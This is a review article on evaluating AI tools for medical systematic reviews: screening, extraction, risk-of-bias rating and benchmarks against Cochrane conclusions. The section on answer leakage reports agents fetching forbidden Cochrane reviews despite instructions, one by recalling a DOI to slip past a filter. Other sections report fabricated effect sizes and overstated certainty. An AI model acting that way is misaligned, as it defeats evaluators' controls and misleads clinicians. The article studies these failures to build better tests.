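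The claims about otto-SR changed between versions. The 2025 preprint presented it as an "end-to-end agentic workflow" covering everything from the first search to the analysis. Its abstract also reported that the system had redone the 12 reviews in two days, saving about 12 years of work, and could conduct reviews "autonomously" with "superhuman performance". Cao's conference abstract from May 2026 still includes the two days and the word "superhuman". The revised preprint omits both, describes otto-SR as automating three labour-intensive tasks, and adds the human checks and the risk-of-bias phase. The accuracy figures for screening and extraction are the same in all three, so Cao and colleagues mainly changed the conclusions they draw from them.

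In *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (2025), a news story in *Nature*, Justin Clark of Bond University had objected to the original claims about otto-SR because "it only does two of the big tasks of a review". He pointed out that it did not design the review, search for studies, assess their risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. The revision adds risk of bias assessment. The search is still a serious gap, because Elicit lost most of its studies there and otto-SR has been shown only to screen what a search returns. Clark expected tools that add new studies to existing reviews within a couple of years, but thought that a system able to write a review from scratch would take longer.

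Another problem is that the people who built otto-SR also tested it. Developers who test their own system choose the reviews, write the prompts and decide which studies count as eligible when the system and the original authors disagree. This doesn't make the results wrong, but outsiders can't easily check these choices because the team had not released the system to the public as of 2026, according to a UBC Wiki guide. The librarian who compiled the guide spoke to the developers in 2025 but could not get access to test the system.

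In slides on the National Academies' website, Cochrane scored otto-SR 7 out of 10 for alignment with RAISE, a set of recommendations on the responsible use of AI in reviews. Eight other tools scored between 5 and 8. These scores don't measure accuracy, so independent tests of accuracy need a different design, such as the one that *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* describes for reviews in progress.

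### Judging the risk of bias

Reviewers appraise a study by answering set questions about its methods. For randomised trials, Cochrane now uses RoB 2, in which reviewers rate the risk of bias in each part of the trial as low, some concerns or high. Reviewers can use the Newcastle-Ottawa scale for observational studies and QUADAS-2 for studies of diagnostic tests. These ratings help determine the GRADE certainty of each finding.

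Otto-SR's ratings agreed very closely with the reference for RoB 2 (0.98) and Newcastle-Ottawa (0.95), and less closely for QUADAS-2 (0.74). GPT-4o did far worse in *Large Language Model-Assisted Systematic Review*, with an accuracy of 87.3% for whether researchers had randomised patients properly but only 41.8% for selective reporting (publishing only some of the outcomes). Sollini and colleagues' custom version of ChatGPT also agreed poorly with the human ratings of their cancer studies.

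Part of the difference comes from the measure. Cao and colleagues report AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit when two ratings are close, such as "low risk" and "some concerns". Like AC1, it stays high when most studies fall into one category. If the reference rates 80 of 100 trials as low risk, 15 as having some concerns and 5 as high risk, a model that rates all 100 as low risk gets an AC2 of 0.89 with the common quadratic weights, although it misses all 20 trials with a problem. Its plain accuracy is 80% and its kappa is 0. Otto-SR's AC2 of 0.98 is higher, so it must have done more than repeat the most common rating if its studies had a similar mix. But if nearly all its studies were at low risk, it could have missed several problems and still scored 0.98.

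The reference ratings differ too. Cao and colleagues had adjudicators settle the original ratings before using them as the reference, which should remove careless mistakes. This could also have moved the reference closer to otto-SR if the adjudicators reconsidered only the ratings where otto-SR differed from the original. The GPT-4o test used data from the Cochrane reviews, and expert reviewers often disagree with one another on these ratings, so a model can give a defensible rating and still be marked wrong.

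The two tests also used different versions of the Cochrane tool. The GPT-4o test used the older one, in which reviewers rate the risk of each kind of bias as "low", "high" or "unclear". Random guessing would be right about a third of the time, so 41.8% is a poor result. The newer models and more elaborate workflow in otto-SR probably explain some of its advantage, but these two tests can't show how much.

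A simpler explanation for the gap between GPT-4o's best and worst scores is that some judgements need information the article doesn't contain. An article on a randomised trial usually states how the researchers assigned patients, for instance with a computer-generated list, and a model only has to find the sentence. To judge selective reporting, a reviewer compares the article with the trial's protocol or its entry in a public register and looks for planned outcomes that the article omits. A model that receives only the article can't do this. Review teams also differ in whether they answer "unclear" or "low" when no protocol exists. Giving the model the register entry and the team's own convention would show whether the low score reflects poor judgement or missing information.

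## Matching the conclusions of Cochrane reviews

Many doctors read only the conclusion of a review. A system such as otto-SR may screen records and extract data well but still draw a different conclusion from the evidence than the reviewers did. Three benchmarks test whether models' conclusions match those of Cochrane reviews. MedEvidence gives the model the studies that the reviewers used. SciConBench gives it only a question, so it has to search the web. EvidenceAgentBench requires it to search the medical literature and also scores whether it conveys how certain the evidence is.

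### Answering from the reviewers' own studies

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano et al., 2026) introduces MedEvidence, which is built from 100 Cochrane reviews published between 2014 and 2024. Three annotators turned single findings into 284 questions about whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The model reads the studies behind the finding (full articles for 114 of the 329 studies, only abstracts for the rest) and picks one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" means the reviewers analysed data but couldn't reach a conclusion, and "insufficient data" means they had too little to analyse. The annotators dropped a question if the supplied texts lacked the numbers for studies that carried more than a quarter of the weight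 in the reviewers' meta-analysis.

The best of 25 models, all from 2025 or earlier, was DeepSeek V3, which answered 62.4% of the questions correctly. GPT-4.1 answered 60.4% correctly. Models with extra medical training did no better than the general models they came from, and usually did worse.

Strict marking explains part of the shortfall. The answer had to match one of the five options exactly, and DeepSeek V3 lost a point on a correct "lower" because it put the word in bold. Eight of the models gave a valid answer to fewer than 60% of the questions. With three worked examples in the prompt, the score of Llama 4 Maverick, one of those eight, rose from 44.8% to 63.2%, slightly above DeepSeek V3's best score. Some of that gain probably came from learning the answer format.

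Three clinicians who had no part in the project each answered 20 questions from the same texts, taking about ten minutes per question, and averaged 71.7%. Twenty questions are too few to establish the nine-point gap between clinicians and the best model. But for every question, at least one clinician gave the correct answer, so it was possible to reach the reviewers' answers from the texts.

One error involved three trials comparing bystander resuscitation using continuous chest compressions with the usual method, which pauses for rescue breaths. None of the trials found a significant difference in survival, and the model answered "no difference". But the pooled result favoured continuous compressions (risk ratio 1.21, confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46), because three small differences in the same direction provide stronger evidence together than any of them does alone.

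The other example is a trial of daily COVID-19 testing in schools as an alternative to isolation at home. The reviewers called its effect on infections uncertain, partly because staff test results were missing for about a fifth of the schools. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", citing an interval of 0.75 to 1.22. This interval is compatible with a quarter fewer infections or a fifth more, so it can't show that the two policies are equivalent. All the other models also answered incorrectly, although they had the full article.

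Models did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose. They were also less accurate when the evidence was less certain. Asking them to grade each study before answering didn't solve the problem, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy dropped by nearly 20% with that prompt.

Polzak and colleagues also found that models struggle when studies conflict. DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when every study individually supported the reviewers' answer, but only 41% when none did. Part of this gap comes from the method, because DeepSeek V3 itself judged which answer each study supported. If a question has only one study, that judgment is the same task as answering the question.

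Accuracy generally fell as the supplied texts got longer. For models with about 70 billion parameters (a measure of size), it dropped below 50% once the studies for a question reached roughly 8,000 words. Models with more than 100 billion parameters didn't show this consistent decline. Some of the weaker models could take in only about 6,000 words at a time, so the researchers had to give them longer articles in pieces.

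The effect of full articles is less clear, but strong models seem to gain more from the extra detail than they lose from the extra length. When the researchers replaced full articles with abstracts for the same questions, the best models usually got worse. DeepSeek V3 scored 63.8% on questions that came with abstracts only and 46.0% on those that came with full articles only, but these were different questions, and those with full articles may have been harder.

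### How an answer can leak

A model that has to find the studies itself may find the finished review instead. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) observed agents looking up the Cochrane conclusion even when their instructions forbade it. Models can also get a review's conclusion in several other ways, which affect any test based on published reviews.

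A model trained on text containing a review can recall its conclusion without reading any studies. Polzak and colleagues checked for this by asking five models their questions without supplying the studies. DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell from 62.4% to 32.4%, so it wasn't mainly working from memory. Jung and colleagues avoided the problem for their main test by using only reviews that Cochrane published after January 2025, the latest training cut-off among the eight systems they compared.

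Earlier versions of a review are harder to exclude. Most Cochrane updates leave the conclusion unchanged, so a model may get the conclusion of a 2026 review from its 2019 version. The earlier version may also have a different title, which a filter can miss. Jung and colleagues accept some reliance on earlier versions because human reviewers also build on the previous version when they update a review.

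Derivative pages also carry the answer. A news story, a guideline or a later article can repeat a review's conclusion without naming Cochrane.

Jung and colleagues therefore ran a clean-room test, in which software filters out anything the search tools return that could reveal the review. It drops search results from Cochrane's websites, results with "Cochrane" or the review's title in their title, and anything published after the review. It also blocks web pages that contain the word "Cochrane" or the review's title. In a hand check of 150 tool outputs, the filter caught about 97% of the leaks, including every copy of a Cochrane review. The leaks it missed were indirect, such as news coverage. About 7% of what it removed was harmless.

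Agents can still find gaps in such a filter. DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose training cut-off is not public, recalled a review's digital object identifier (DOI) and used it to fetch the article through the data service of Europe PMC, a large index of biomedical papers. The researchers blocked that route and expect to add more rules as agents find new shortcuts.

### Scoring a conclusion fact by fact

SciConBench, which Jung and colleagues first released in June 2026, has grown to 9,214 questions, one for each Cochrane review they collected. A model turns each review's stated objective into a question, and the authors' conclusions serve as the reference answer. Medical students checked 100 of the questions and judged 92% of them faithful to the objective.

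Both the agent's answer and the reference are paragraphs, so exact matching can't score them. Jung and colleagues have a language model split each paragraph into atomic facts, each containing a single piece of information. For example, one Cochrane review concludes that surgery to remove the clot after a certain type of brain haemorrhage may improve patients' function, may reduce deaths overall and may reduce deaths within 30 days, which makes three atomic facts. The software then rewrites each fact to make sense on its own and removes duplicates and facts irrelevant to the question.

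A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, labels each fact in the agent's answer as supported by the review, contradicted by it, or neither. Precision is the supported share multiplied by one minus the contradicted share:

precision = (supported / all facts) × (1 − contradicted / all facts)

Recall is the share of the facts in the authors' conclusions that the agent's answer covers.

Suppose an answer contains ten facts, of which the review supports six, contradicts one and doesn't mention three. Precision is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. If the answer covers half of the review's facts, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.52.

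The penalty for contradictions is mild. If the contradicted fact had been absent from the review, precision would have been 0.60. An answer that says a treatment raises mortality when the review found that it lowers mortality therefore loses only six points more than if it had added a harmless fact instead.

Jung and colleagues tested the judge on 129 facts for precision and 119 for recall, which two doctors had also labelled. The doctors agreed with each other on 69% of the precision labels and 83% of the recall labels. The judge agreed with them on 70% and 85% on average, so it did about as well as a third doctor would have. Because the doctors disagreed so often on precision, the score of any single answer is rough. Averaging over thousands of facts reduces random error, but not any bias towards particular systems. The judge sometimes treated clinical terms with the same meaning as different,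 which would lower the scores of systems that paraphrase more.

### Scores with the review visible and hidden

The main test used 268 reviews. Each system answered with ordinary search tools, and again in the clean room. Three models also answered without any tools. The table shows average F1 for six of the eight systems.

| System | No search | Review can be found | Review hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
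| o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | not tested | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | not tested | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

Hiding the review lowered every system's score, by amounts ranging from 0.020 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.172 for Sonar Reasoning Pro. The Sonar figure is less reliable because Perplexity's systems couldn't run in the researchers' search environment and had to use the company's search filters instead.

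The best clean-room score, 0.337, is almost the same as GPT-5.1's score without search, 0.332. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro scored lower when they searched with the review hidden than when they didn't search at all. So searching the original studies improved these systems' scores little, and most of the benefit of search came from finding the review or pages based on it. In September 2026 Jung and colleagues tested seven newer models in the clean room, on 185 reviews published since July 2025. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, and the other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The newest models may have been trained on some of the older reviews, so part of GPT-6.1 Sol's lead could come from memorization.

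Three consumer tools answered the original 268 questions with nothing hidden. Google AI Mode scored 0.361, Google AI Overview 0.384, and OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, 0.522. About half of OpenEvidence's answers contained at least one fact that contradicted the review, partly because the answers were long. They averaged nearly 30 facts each, and only 3% of those facts contradicted the review.

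The reviews' own conclusions, submitted as if an agent had written them, scored 0.95 on a sample of 100. This shows that splitting conclusions into facts and judging them lowers the score only slightly, but 0.95 isn't a human baseline. A second team of experts who reviewed the same evidence independently would word their conclusion differently and stress other outcomes, and nobody knows how far below 0.95 they would score.

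Jung and colleagues closely read 20 agent logs and found retrieval errors in 6 and errors in drawing the conclusion in 18. Some agents turned "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that the treatment works, even after retrieving the review. Others reported effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. Gemini 3 Pro described "high-quality evidence" that the DASH diet prevents heart disease, although the Cochrane review rates the evidence as low to very low certainty.

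### True facts that the review leaves out

This scoring can count a true fact against an agent. The judge compares each fact with the review's abstract and plain-language summary, so precision falls if an agent correctly reports the dose in a large trial and the abstract doesn't mention it. This most affects models that report many facts. GPT-5.1 wrote about 53 facts per answer in the clean room, while the authors' conclusions averaged about 10.

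Such facts account for most of the precision that systems lose. In o3-deep-research's clean-room answers, the review supported 45.0% of the facts, contradicted 6.3% and didn't settle the other 48.7%. If all the unsettled facts were true and counted as supported, precision would be about 0.88. Recall would stay at 0.34, because it depends only on how much of the review's conclusion the answer covers. F1 would then be roughly 0.49, well below the 0.95 for the reviewers' own text.

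The objection therefore weakens the precision scores a lot, but it doesn't change the main result that the answers omit most of what the reviewers concluded. The real precision lies between the two figures, since some of the unsupported facts are fabricated statistics. Checking a sample of the unsupported facts against the original studies would show how many are true.

Recall is also an imperfect measure, because authors' conclusions often contain judgements, such as certainty ratings, that depend on the review team's analysis. An agent that can't see the review may reach a different but defensible judgement and lose credit.

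### Whether the wording fits the certainty

Gumus's EvidenceAgentBench tests whether answers convey how much certainty the evidence supports. The benchmark has 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between 2 July and 13 October 2026. Each question covers one comparison and one main outcome. The agent searches PubMed and Europe PMC, reads abstracts and submits a structured answer. A judge model then marks the answer against a points-based rubric.

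| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Right direction of effect | +3 |
| Size of the effect, with its interval | +2 |
| GRADE certainty within one level of the review's | +2 |
| At least two relevant sources that the agent retrieved | +2 |
| Wording that fits the certainty | +1 |
| A reason for the lowered certainty, where the abstract gives one | +1 |
| The main harm, or a second outcome | +1 |
| Citing a source that the agent never retrieved | −6 |
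| Citing an irrelevant source | −4 |
| Overclaiming, such as presenting an effect as proven | −3 |
| Advice for an individual patient | −3 |
| Refusing to answer | −2 |

The score for each question is the points earned minus penalties, divided by the positive points available, with a minimum of zero. One question is whether counselling, nicotine replacement and support after discharge help psychiatric inpatients to stop smoking. The review found, with low certainty, that they do (risk ratio 1.81). Eleven points are available. A complete answer that says the programme "increases" abstinence, when low certainty calls for "may increase", scores 10 out of 11, or 0.91. If the answer also cites a source that the agent never retrieved, it loses six more points and scores 0.36.

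The rubric therefore penalizes citation errors heavily and wording problems lightly. Across all runs, ten answers cited an identifier that the agent had not retrieved, and in eight of them the agent had mistyped one that it had retrieved. All ten scored below the pass mark of 0.6, and nine would have passed without the penalty.

Gumus ran each question three times with tools that could find the review. For 40 of the questions, each agent also did one clean-room run, in which the tools returned only records published before the reviewers' search date and no Cochrane reviews.

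| Agent | Review can be found | Review hidden | Answers submitted with review hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 0.895 | 0.432 | 27 of 40 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0.888 | 0.570 | 39 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.876 | 0.434 | 31 of 40 |
| Ornith 1.5 | 0.839 | 0.320 | 20 of 40 |

Gumus tested only these four systems. All are open models that ran on one laptop, so the scores don't show how well the leading commercial systems perform. Gumus drafted the rubrics from the reviews' abstracts, and doctors were still checking the rubrics in late November 2026.

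When the review was available, the agents found it in 83 to 87% of runs but retrieved only 4 to 6% of the studies it cites. The high scores therefore measure how well an agent finds and reports an existing review, which is what a doctor with a common question needs. Answers failed 2.3% of the time when the agent had read the review, compared with 29.8% when it had never retrieved it.

The scores of 0.84 to 0.90 are much higher than those on SciConBench, where no system got much above 0.5 even when it could find the review. The scoring explains much of the difference. In EvidenceAgentBench, an answer about one outcome has to meet a short list of criteria, and extra true statements don't lower the score. In SciConBench, an answer has to cover everything in the authors' conclusions, and every statement that the review doesn't support lowers the score.

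The low clean-room scores partly reflect poor use of the search budget. In 43 of the 160 runs, the agent kept rewording its searches until it reached the limit of 40 messages and never answered. The agents' average scores on submitted answers were close, from 0.56 to 0.64. Gumus gave three of the agents 80 messages on the 24 questions where at least one agent had run out. Muse Glimmer and Ornith 1.5 each gained about 0.29 on these questions and Qwen3.8 gained 0.07, so the ranking depends on the budget. Even an ideal agent probably couldn't score 1.0, because it can't always reconstruct the reviewers' pooled estimate from older abstracts.

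When agents could find the review, their most frequent fault was wording that didn't match the certainty of the evidence. This occurred in 19 to 33% of runs, depending on the agent, and in 48% of runs on questions with low-certainty evidence. In most of these answers, the agent named an acceptable certainty level but stated the effect as if the evidence were stronger. A reader who skims will see the confident sentence and may miss the rating further down.

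Of the answers with this fault, 78% were too strong and 15% too weak, and most of the rest hedged in words that the judge didn't accept. Even when agents had read the review, 18% of their answers still overstated the effect. An AI model, not a doctor, assigned these labels. Nearly half of the overstatements were plain statements that a treatment makes "little or no difference", and Gumus leaves it to the doctors to decide whether those should lose the point.

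Agents in the clean room, which couldn't see the review, tended to understate certainty instead. Gumus had an AI model code a sample of failed answers, and of the 17 from the clean room, 10 gave a certainty below the review's and 2 overclaimed. An agent that has seen only a few abstracts has good reason to be cautious, because it lacks the pooled analysis that justified the reviewers' rating.

Gumus also checked whether answers leaked from earlier versions of the reviews. All four agents scored 0.03 to 0.15 higher on questions whose review had an earlier version with the same conclusion than on questions without an earlier version. Gumus would expect this pattern if agents answered from the old version. But three of the four also scored higher when the earlier version had reached a different conclusion, when copying it would have lowered their scores. Topics that Cochrane has reviewed before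 may simply be easier to search.

### Overgeneralised summaries of single studies

Models also overstate results when they only have to summarise a text in front of them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways of widening a claim:

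- dropping the quantity, so that a result about some patients becomes a statement about patients in general;
- moving from the past to the present tense;
- turning a finding into a recommendation.

Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives an example in which a change of tense turns a treatment that "was effective in this study" into one that "is effective". In GRADE terms, such an unqualified statement is suitable only for high-certainty evidence, which a single study rarely provides.

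Six of the ten models made broad claims significantly more often than the original texts did. The table shows the results for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which contained a broad claim. One prompt asked only for a summary, and another told the model to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Summaries with a broad claim, simple prompt | With the accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
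| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the models, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim. Those odds were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Temperature controls how random the text is, but people who use chatbots through a website usually can't change this setting. Peters and Chin-Yee also recommend prompts that require the past tense.

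Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with those that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad claim were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in how often they made broad claims.

The test measures faithfulness to the text, so a claim broader than the text can still be correct. If many trials have shown that a drug works, writing that it "is effective" is reasonable even in a summary of one more trial. But a reader who asked for a summary of that trial can't tell which claims the model has widened.

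The newest models in the comparison date from early 2025, and several of them did worse than older ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) examines a possible cause but doesn't repeat the summary test. Models rated scientific conclusions, including broad claims without a quantity, more highly than laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred the broad form for reporting science, which the human respondents clearly disliked. If models rate such claims as more credible than people do, that could explain why they write them so often, though the ratings alone don't prove it.

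## Trials of AI assistance inside reviews in progress

Most tests of AI tools score a model's unchecked output. Review teams usually have a person check the output before using it, so the quality of a published review depends on how many errors remain after the check.

The accuracy of a finished table depends on the person checking it as well as on the model. If a model gets 85% of items right and its checker corrects four errors out of five, the finished table is 97% right. If a better model gets 95% right, but its checker has come to trust it and corrects only one error in five, the table is 96% right. Tables that people make without a model also contain errors. Researchers therefore have one group work with the tool and another without it, on the same studies, and compare the finished tables. If they do this while the review is still in progress, the model can't have had access to the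 answers, because nobody has published them yet.

### Six reviews with and without Claude

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, ran this comparison inside six ongoing reviews of interventions, a design called a study within a review. Each review team chose the items to extract, then one person extracted them from the articles and a second person checked the result. A separate team prompted Claude to extract the same items and had a person check its table. They used Claude 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, all now at least two years old. The reviews supplied 63 studies and 9,341 items.

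Adjudicators then compared the two tables without knowing which team had made each one, following a procedure that Gartlehner (2024) describes in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*. One adjudicator looked for entries that differed, checked them against the article, decided which team was wrong and graded the error. A second adjudicator reviewed all the differences, and a third settled any dispute between the first two. An error was major if it could lead to wrong conclusions when left uncorrected.

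Blinding requires care because a model's phrasing can identify its output. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a protocol for a similar comparison, has the checker delete remarks that reply to the prompt, such as a note that the mean age was missing and the model gave the median instead.

| Measure | Claude with a human checker | People only |
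|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (95% confidence interval) | 91.0% (90.4–91.6) | 89.0% (88.3–89.6) |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Items with an error | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Claude with a checker did slightly better than the human-only method on every measure. The tables made with Claude had about 13 errors per study and the human-only tables about 16, out of an average of 148 items. About four errors per study were major with either method.

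The confidence intervals are as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 items were independent, but errors cluster within studies and topics, so the real uncertainty is larger. Gartlehner's slides give separate results for the two earliest reviews, and error rates differed much more between the two topics than between the two methods. In the review on preventing mental health disorders in children and adolescents, 5.5% of items had errors with Claude and 6.5% without. In the review on the care of bereaved people, 13.6% had errors with Claude and 15.4% without, though the tables made with Claude had slightly more major errors (3.9% against 3.4%).

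In an earlier test, Claude alone scored 96.3% on 160 items from ten drug trials, higher than the 91.0% it reached in live reviews with a person checking its work. The items in the earlier test were probably easier, because the drug trials were well reported and the team had carefully defined the 16 fields in advance.

The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that a language model "can improve accuracy". The published article concluded only that AI assistance may be a viable and more efficient alternative to human-only extraction, which describes a two-point difference more fairly. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and RTI International, the research institute where Gartlehner works, funded the study.

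### Why the tables matched on only 77.2% of items

Both tables were right about 90% of the time, yet they matched on only 77.2% of items, mainly because the teams made their errors on different items. Differences in wording don't explain the gap, because the adjudicators counted two entries as matching if they gave the same facts. If every matching entry counts as correct, errors by either team can explain mismatches on at most 20.0% of items (9.0% plus 11.0%). The tables differed on 22.8%, so on at least 2.8% of items, or about 260, the entries differed although neither was wrong.

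Gartlehner traces such cases to vague definitions or prompts, so clearer instructions would help people and models equally. In one example, a team extracted intention-to-treat results, which count all patients in the group to which the researchers assigned them. The other team extracted per-protocol results, which count only the patients who followed the treatment plan. Both sets of numbers are in the article, but a reviewer who mixes them in one meta-analysis may bias the result.

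The adjudicators checked the articles only where the tables differed, so mistakes that both teams made counted as correct. This probably makes both accuracy figures slightly too high, but it doesn't affect the difference between them.

The 99% precision leaves out missed items, the most common error in both groups. The 2026 protocol also counts wrong values, along with missing ones, as false negatives. If Gartlehner and colleagues did the same, their precision shows only that the teams rarely filled in a field that should have been empty, not that 99% of the values in the tables were right.

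Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that it took subjective judgement to decide whether entries matched and how serious errors were, and that the teams found it hard to record their time consistently. In slides, Gartlehner adds that differences between individuals can strongly affect such a study. The human-only team also belonged to the review team, so it probably knew the topic better, which would have favoured its tables.

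### A randomised trial with five reviewers

In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) randomised whether participants got help from a model, outside a live review. Four doctors and a pharmacist at a Japanese centre for infectious diseases each worked through four articles on mpox, a viral disease. For each article, software assigned them either the English article alone or a Japanese summary that OpenAI's o3 model had written in advance. They then filled in a form with a summary, an assessment of the article and a proposed clinical action. The model helped only with the summary.

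The form took an average of 27.5 minutes with the model's summary (9 tasks) and 34.5 minutes without it (11 tasks). After adjusting for differences between people and articles, the researchers estimated a saving of 7.9 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster. They had planned the trial to detect a 10-minute difference, so the trial was too small to determine whether a smaller saving is real. They reported 100% accuracy in both groups.

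Challener and O'Horo objected that an abstract would contain everything the form asked of the model. They also rebuilt the software and examined the trial's published data. The article reports six papers, but the data contain only four. Two of these are narrative reviews, which have no results section. For the other two, the 10,000-character limit cut off some or all of the results. In each case the model received less than a third of the text.

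The accuracy score also looks too generous. One participant wrote that enrolment in a vaccine study began on 19 April 2022, but the study's title gives 19 August. The same participant reported 309 vaccinated patients, but 309 was the number of people with mpox whom the study compared with controls. Ishikane, who judged all the summaries alone without knowing who had used the model, marked this one as accurate. Challener and O'Horo don't say whether that participant had the model's summary, so the errors show weak marking but don't show that the model was at fault.

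They also found a problem with the timing. One participant summarised the same article twice, 11 days apart, taking 58 minutes without the model and then 36 minutes with it. Already knowing the article probably helped the second time, and the 22-minute difference is nearly three times the average effect. The reviewers with the model also read Japanese, their native language, while the others read English, so translation may account for some of the time saved. Ishikane and colleagues don't appear to have replied in print. Their trial shows that such a system can work in practice, but it gives little evidence about speed and almost none about extracting numerical results.

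### How much time it saves

Claude saved a median of 41 minutes per study across the six reviews. In the two earliest, the median time per study fell from 142 to 95 minutes, but the saving was 72 minutes in the review on mental health and 22 in the one on bereavement. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* found a saving of 22 minutes. In that test, extraction with a human check took less than 14 minutes per study, of which the model took 26.6 seconds.

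Human checking therefore takes up almost all the remaining time. A faster model won't shorten the work much, and reviewers can save more time only by checking less. This makes time savings hard to interpret unless researchers also report the errors that remain.

The savings are also small compared with the time a whole review takes. The six reviews averaged 10 or 11 studies each, so saving 41 minutes per study comes to about seven hours per review. A review often takes more than a year, according to the protocol for *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*. Savings should be larger in reviews with hundreds of studies, because writing the prompts takes about as long for five studies as for 500.

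### Elicit's noninferiority trial

In a product announcement, Elicit cites a randomised noninferiority trial in which its tool had a fabrication rate of 1.0% across 5,100 data points, matching experienced human reviewers. The announcement refers to a preprint but doesn't give its title or authors, or identify who ran and paid for the trial, so readers can't check the design or judge how independent the trial was. This trial is separate from the evaluation by Tang and colleagues.

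A noninferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a preset margin. The announcement doesn't give the margin. If the 5,100 points were split evenly between the tool and the reviewers, and each fabricated 1.0%, the trial could rule out the tool's fabrication rate being more than about half a percentage point above the reviewers'. That would be a strong result, though clustering of errors within articles would weaken it.

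But fabrication is only one kind of error, and fairly rare. A tool that left half of the fields blank could have a fabrication rate of zero. The announcement reports no comparison with people on missing or wrong values.

*Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer* (2025) measured overall accuracy in a review of psychological factors in skin conditions. Elicit was right on 81.4% of 602 items from 43 studies, and the human reviewers on 86.7%. The researchers report that the difference was not statistically significant, but this does not show that Elicit was noninferior, since the best estimate is still that it was about five points worse. A gap of that size on 602 independent items would normally be significant, so the researchers probably compared a smaller number of averages.

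### Do people catch the model's errors?

People who check a model's work may come to trust it and stop looking closely. The Claude study offers some evidence on this, because nearly every error it counted had already got past a human checker. After the check, 9.0% of items in Claude's tables still had an error, compared with 11.0% in the tables that people had drafted, so the checkers let through no more errors when the draft came from a model.

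This is weak evidence that the checkers reviewed the model's work just as carefully, because the study compared only the finished tables. The share of errors they caught depends on how many Claude had made. They removed 40% of its errors if its drafts were 85% correct, about as accurate as those of newer models in the orthopaedic review by Vivekanantha and colleagues, but only 10% if the drafts were 90% correct.

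Missing values are harder to catch than wrong ones. A checker can check each value in the table against the article, but finding a missing value means rereading the article without knowing what to look for. This may be why missing items were the most common error with both methods. Checkers could start with the cells the model left empty.

People also miss errors when they check other people. In the 2019 trial of extraction methods, 16% of items still had errors after one person extracted the data and another verified it. For *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), 100 postgraduate students extracted data from drug trials and from trials of other treatments, in random order, and a further check followed. As the title indicates, the researchers concluded that two people were not enough to minimize errors.

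Some developers report only the corrections that people made. For *ReviewPilot* (2026), a system of several AI agents that screens studies and extracts data, people checked the output of two reviews against the sources and corrected three values, for example by restoring missing participant counts in the review on human–computer interaction. Three corrections could mean that the system was accurate or that the check was superficial, and only a second, independent check could show which.

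None of these studies measures over-reliance directly. To do that, researchers would plant known errors in a model's table and count how many the checkers correct, ideally while telling some checkers that a person had made the table. The 2026 protocol describes a similar test, but with the model checking its own work. Its researchers will have Claude Sonnet 4.6 extract data from 100 trials in children, then give it back some of its entries, including ones that an adjudicator has found to be wrong, and count how many it corrects. They will also rerun the extraction after a week and after a month to see whether the answers change.

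Some review teams do their own work before looking at the model's answers, so that the model can't influence their first reading. In *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, two people extracted the data independently and then compared their table with Claude's. Working in this order saves the reviewers no time.

A model can instead replace the second person. For *Adherence to ecological momentary assessment studies in children and adolescents with psychopathology*, pairs of people extracted data from 67 studies, and one person worked alongside Elicit on the other 63. The reviewers estimated that each study took one person 30 to 60 minutes, so Elicit saved roughly 30 to 60 hours. When two people disagreed, they discussed the item, but when a person disagreed with Elicit, that same person usually decided which answer was right. This creates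 the opposite risk, that reviewers defend their own mistakes against a correct answer from the model. Having someone else settle the differences would avoid this risk but could take a while, since there would be about 34 differences per study if the mismatch in the Claude study is typical.

### CESAR: testing tools in Cochrane updates

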